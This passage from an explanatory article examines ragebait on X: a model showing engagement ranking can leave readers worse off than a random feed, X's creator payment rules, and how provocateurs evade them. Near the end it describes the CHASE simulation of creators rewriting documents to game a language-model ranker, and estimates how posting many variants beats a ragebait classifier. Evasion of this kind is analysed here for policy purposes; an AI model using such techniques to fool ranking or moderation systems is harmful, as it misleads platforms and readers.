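1. All creators choose their q and b at the same time.
2. The platform sets aside posts with a negative value to the reader, who wouldn't open them, and shows the most engaging of the rest.
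3. The creator of that post earns 1, and every creator pays their own costs.

Bait is the easiest way to raise engagement, so creators add as much as they can without making the reader leave. To add more, they have to raise the post's quality. If α and t are both 1, a post with no quality can carry one unit of bait, and a post with a quality of 0.5 can carry 1.5. The most engaging posts therefore have the most bait and the most quality, like a carefully researched video on tipping law that opens by calling all waiters thieves.

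No creator can settle on a single choice, because a rival could win by doing slightly more. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy, creators choose at random. With two creators, each is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 1. Someone who spends 0.6 wins 60% of the time and earns 0.6 on average, which is exactly what they spent, and no other amount does better.

The table applies the formulas to two creators, with α and t at 1, and gives averages for the post that the reader sees.

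| Posts ranked by | Cost of bait (γ) | Quality | Bait | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Quality alone | Either | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Chance | Either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When bait takes no effort to produce, switching from random recommendations to engagement ranking raises quality from 0 to 0.67 and bait from 0 to 1.67. The reader gets no more from this feed than from closing the app, but would get a value of 1 from the effortless posts in a random feed. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is always worse for readers than random recommendations if readers are all alike and get some value from effortless posts.

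They also prove that quality falls as bait takes more effort to produce, because creators have less effort left for quality. They suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them. That advice looks doubtful for ragebait, because the table shows that when bait takes less effort, posts get better but contain even more bait, and the reader ends up slightly worse off.

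The results change when readers differ. If tolerance for bait varies widely, each creator may aim at one small group and invest little in quality. Engagement ranking can then produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. But with two groups of readers, a version of the model based on watch time includes cases where engagement ranking serves readers better than chance. The model also assumes that people never open a post that makes them worse off, but real readers do, which gives creators room for more bait. Ranking by quality is an ideal, since a platform can't observe quality directly.

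Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between quality and bait in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users. They measured a tweet's quality by its likes and bait by how angry its author seemed. Angrier tweets in the algorithmic feed tended to have more likes, but the correlation was only 0.13. Likes are also a poor measure of quality here, since people may like an angry tweet because they share the anger.

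Some posters want angry replies for their own sake. *Spiral of Silence* analyses a different model, in which hostile reactions normally discourage people from posting. In that model, more toxic content survives moderation when toxic users enjoy those reactions.

### What platforms pay for

X began sharing advertising revenue with creators in July 2023. Mercante (2026) reports in *X creates a new revenue model for creators* that premium subscribers could qualify with 500 verified followers and 5 million organic impressions (views) in three months, even if they got those views by ragebaiting. According to the software vendor OpenTweet (2026), the money came from ads X showed among the replies, which gave creators a direct reason to start arguments.

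Robby Lefkowitz, the ragebaiter who says he stands by 80% of his posts, earned a little under $80,000 from X. His breakthrough was a screenshot of a woman cancelling a date because the man wouldn't say whether he had voted for Zohran Mamdani. It drew more than 50 million views, and his next fortnightly payment was "in the thousands". He told Roytburg that "any engagement is good". He also admitted inventing a dating story that he had posted with a stranger's photo.

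Many of the creators Angèle Christin interviewed felt exhausted and depressed by unstable income, the pressure to post constantly, and the difficulty of working out what the algorithm rewards. She told Stanford that successful creators eventually look for other income, but by then new ones are posting equally inflammatory material. Removing individual provocateurs may therefore achieve little while such material is still rewarded.

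Creators also act on guesses about the ranking. Shim and Jhaver (2025), in *The Pin of Shame*, interviewed creators who pin hostile comments where everyone will see them. Some accept being hurt by the comments because they hope the algorithm will reward the controversy. They might continue after a platform stopped rewarding hostile replies, unless the platform told them about the change and they believed it.

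X has been tightening its payment rules. In spring 2026 it began shifting revenue to original authors from accounts that repost their work (MediaPost, *X Prioritizes Original Content By Cutting Aggregator Payouts*). When X announced its July rule against soliciting engagement, Nikita Bier said Grok had become better at catching offenders but didn't say how many it had caught. Hutchinson reports that the only figure Bier gave, 1.5 million posts in one payment cycle, was for stolen content.

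Three weeks later, X closed the scheme to new members. In *New rules revealed*, Pavithran quotes X's head of creators, Allegra Jacchia, calling the scheme's incentives "misaligned" because some people were earning money from other people's content. Her complaint was about copying rather than provocation.

The replacement, Original Content Rewards, opened on 8 September. It pays for views of original posts by premium subscribers in the main feed, and applicants need 500,000 such views in 90 days. Its rules exclude copied posts, requests for engagement and anything "potentially harmful". Creators no longer earn from ads among the replies, but payouts still depend partly on "meaningful engagement and conversation", according to Pavithran. A provocateur could benefit if X counts arguments as conversation.

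X accepted Lefkowitz into the new scheme on its first day, and he says the company has never contacted him about breaking a rule. That is only one case, but a payment rule against ragebait would have to affect people like him to work. X hasn't released figures showing whether paid creators now post less ragebait.

X can most easily enforce rules about facts it can check. Since March, for instance, creators who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without saying so have risked losing payments for 90 days. The tipper can comply with every such rule, because his videos are original and he never asks for replies.

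X could also choose whom to pay. *X launches new bonus program for video creators* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes cash bonuses that only invited users can earn. Invitations are harder to game than a payout formula, but they make payment depend more on the company's preferences. According to Social Media Today, Elon Musk had already dropped an earlier change to payouts after some of his favourite users complained.

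Payment rules don't affect unpaid provocateurs, and professional ones can also earn money elsewhere. The betting site Polymarket paid Lefkowitz $1,500 for a single post, and he also runs a coaching business.

### Ways round a rule

The best recent evidence of evasion on social media comes from copied videos. People disguised stolen videos with watermarks, new introductions and other edits. In July, X improved its detection so that payment for these copies goes to the original uploader. Ragebait is harder to detect this way because there is no original to compare it with.

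*CHASE* (2026) simulates creators who repeatedly rewrite their documents so that a language model will rank the documents higher. Over 20 rounds in six subject areas, the features that raised a document's rank became a worse guide to its independently judged quality, though the pattern varied a lot by subject. The simulation concerns AI search rather than social feeds, but a platform that used a fixed language model to detect ragebait could face a similar problem.

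A provocateur can soften the wording, present the insult as a joke, or put it in a picture. Christin mentions a fake video of President Trump in a gold crown, dumping brown sludge on protesters from a plane. The video needed no words, so a text classifier would have had no text to analyze. She adds that generative AI makes such material easier and faster to produce.

AI also makes it easy to try many versions of a post. The Tokyo classifier missed about 14% of ragebait in its test. If its errors were independent, someone who posted ten versions of the same provocation would have a 77% chance of getting at least one past it. The real chance is probably lower, since a classifier that detects one version will often detect the others.

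The provocateur would also need to know which version of the post had escaped restriction. He could use X's downloadable file of labels to find out, but the waitress could also use it to learn that X has wrongly restricted her complaint, so a platform can't simply withhold the file from everyone to thwart him.

| Measure | How a provocateur might get round it | What makes that difficult |
|---|---|---|
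| Text classifier | Reword the post, use irony or switch to images | Demotion is hard to notice, and the platform can retrain the model |
| Lower weight on replies | Provoke shares, clicks or longer viewing instead | Viewers have to behave differently, so new wording alone isn't enough |
| Payment rule | Stay just within the rules or find sponsors | A new account has to qualify for payment again |

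A weight change is probably the hardest of the three to evade, but it can create new ways to game the ranking. For example, X's boost for friends' posts rewards someone who promises to "follow everyone who replies", because that person's future posts will rank higher for anyone who follows back. Bier used this same offer as his example of soliciting engagement, so X needs its payment rule partly to protect its ranking change. X's labels for posts that solicit replies may also help.

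New accounts are a problem mainly for systems that rely on an account's history. They are less useful for getting around a payment rule, because a poster who starts over loses the followers and views needed to qualify. But a single viral post can make up much of that loss. Lefkowitz says his post about the cancelled date brought him roughly half his following.

Professionals have the time and motive to test a classifier, while people like the waitress usually post once without testing it. Evasion would therefore leave a larger share of the remaining flags wrong. If half of the ragebait that the Tokyo classifier now catches evaded it and nothing else changed, its estimated precision would fall from 55% to 38%.
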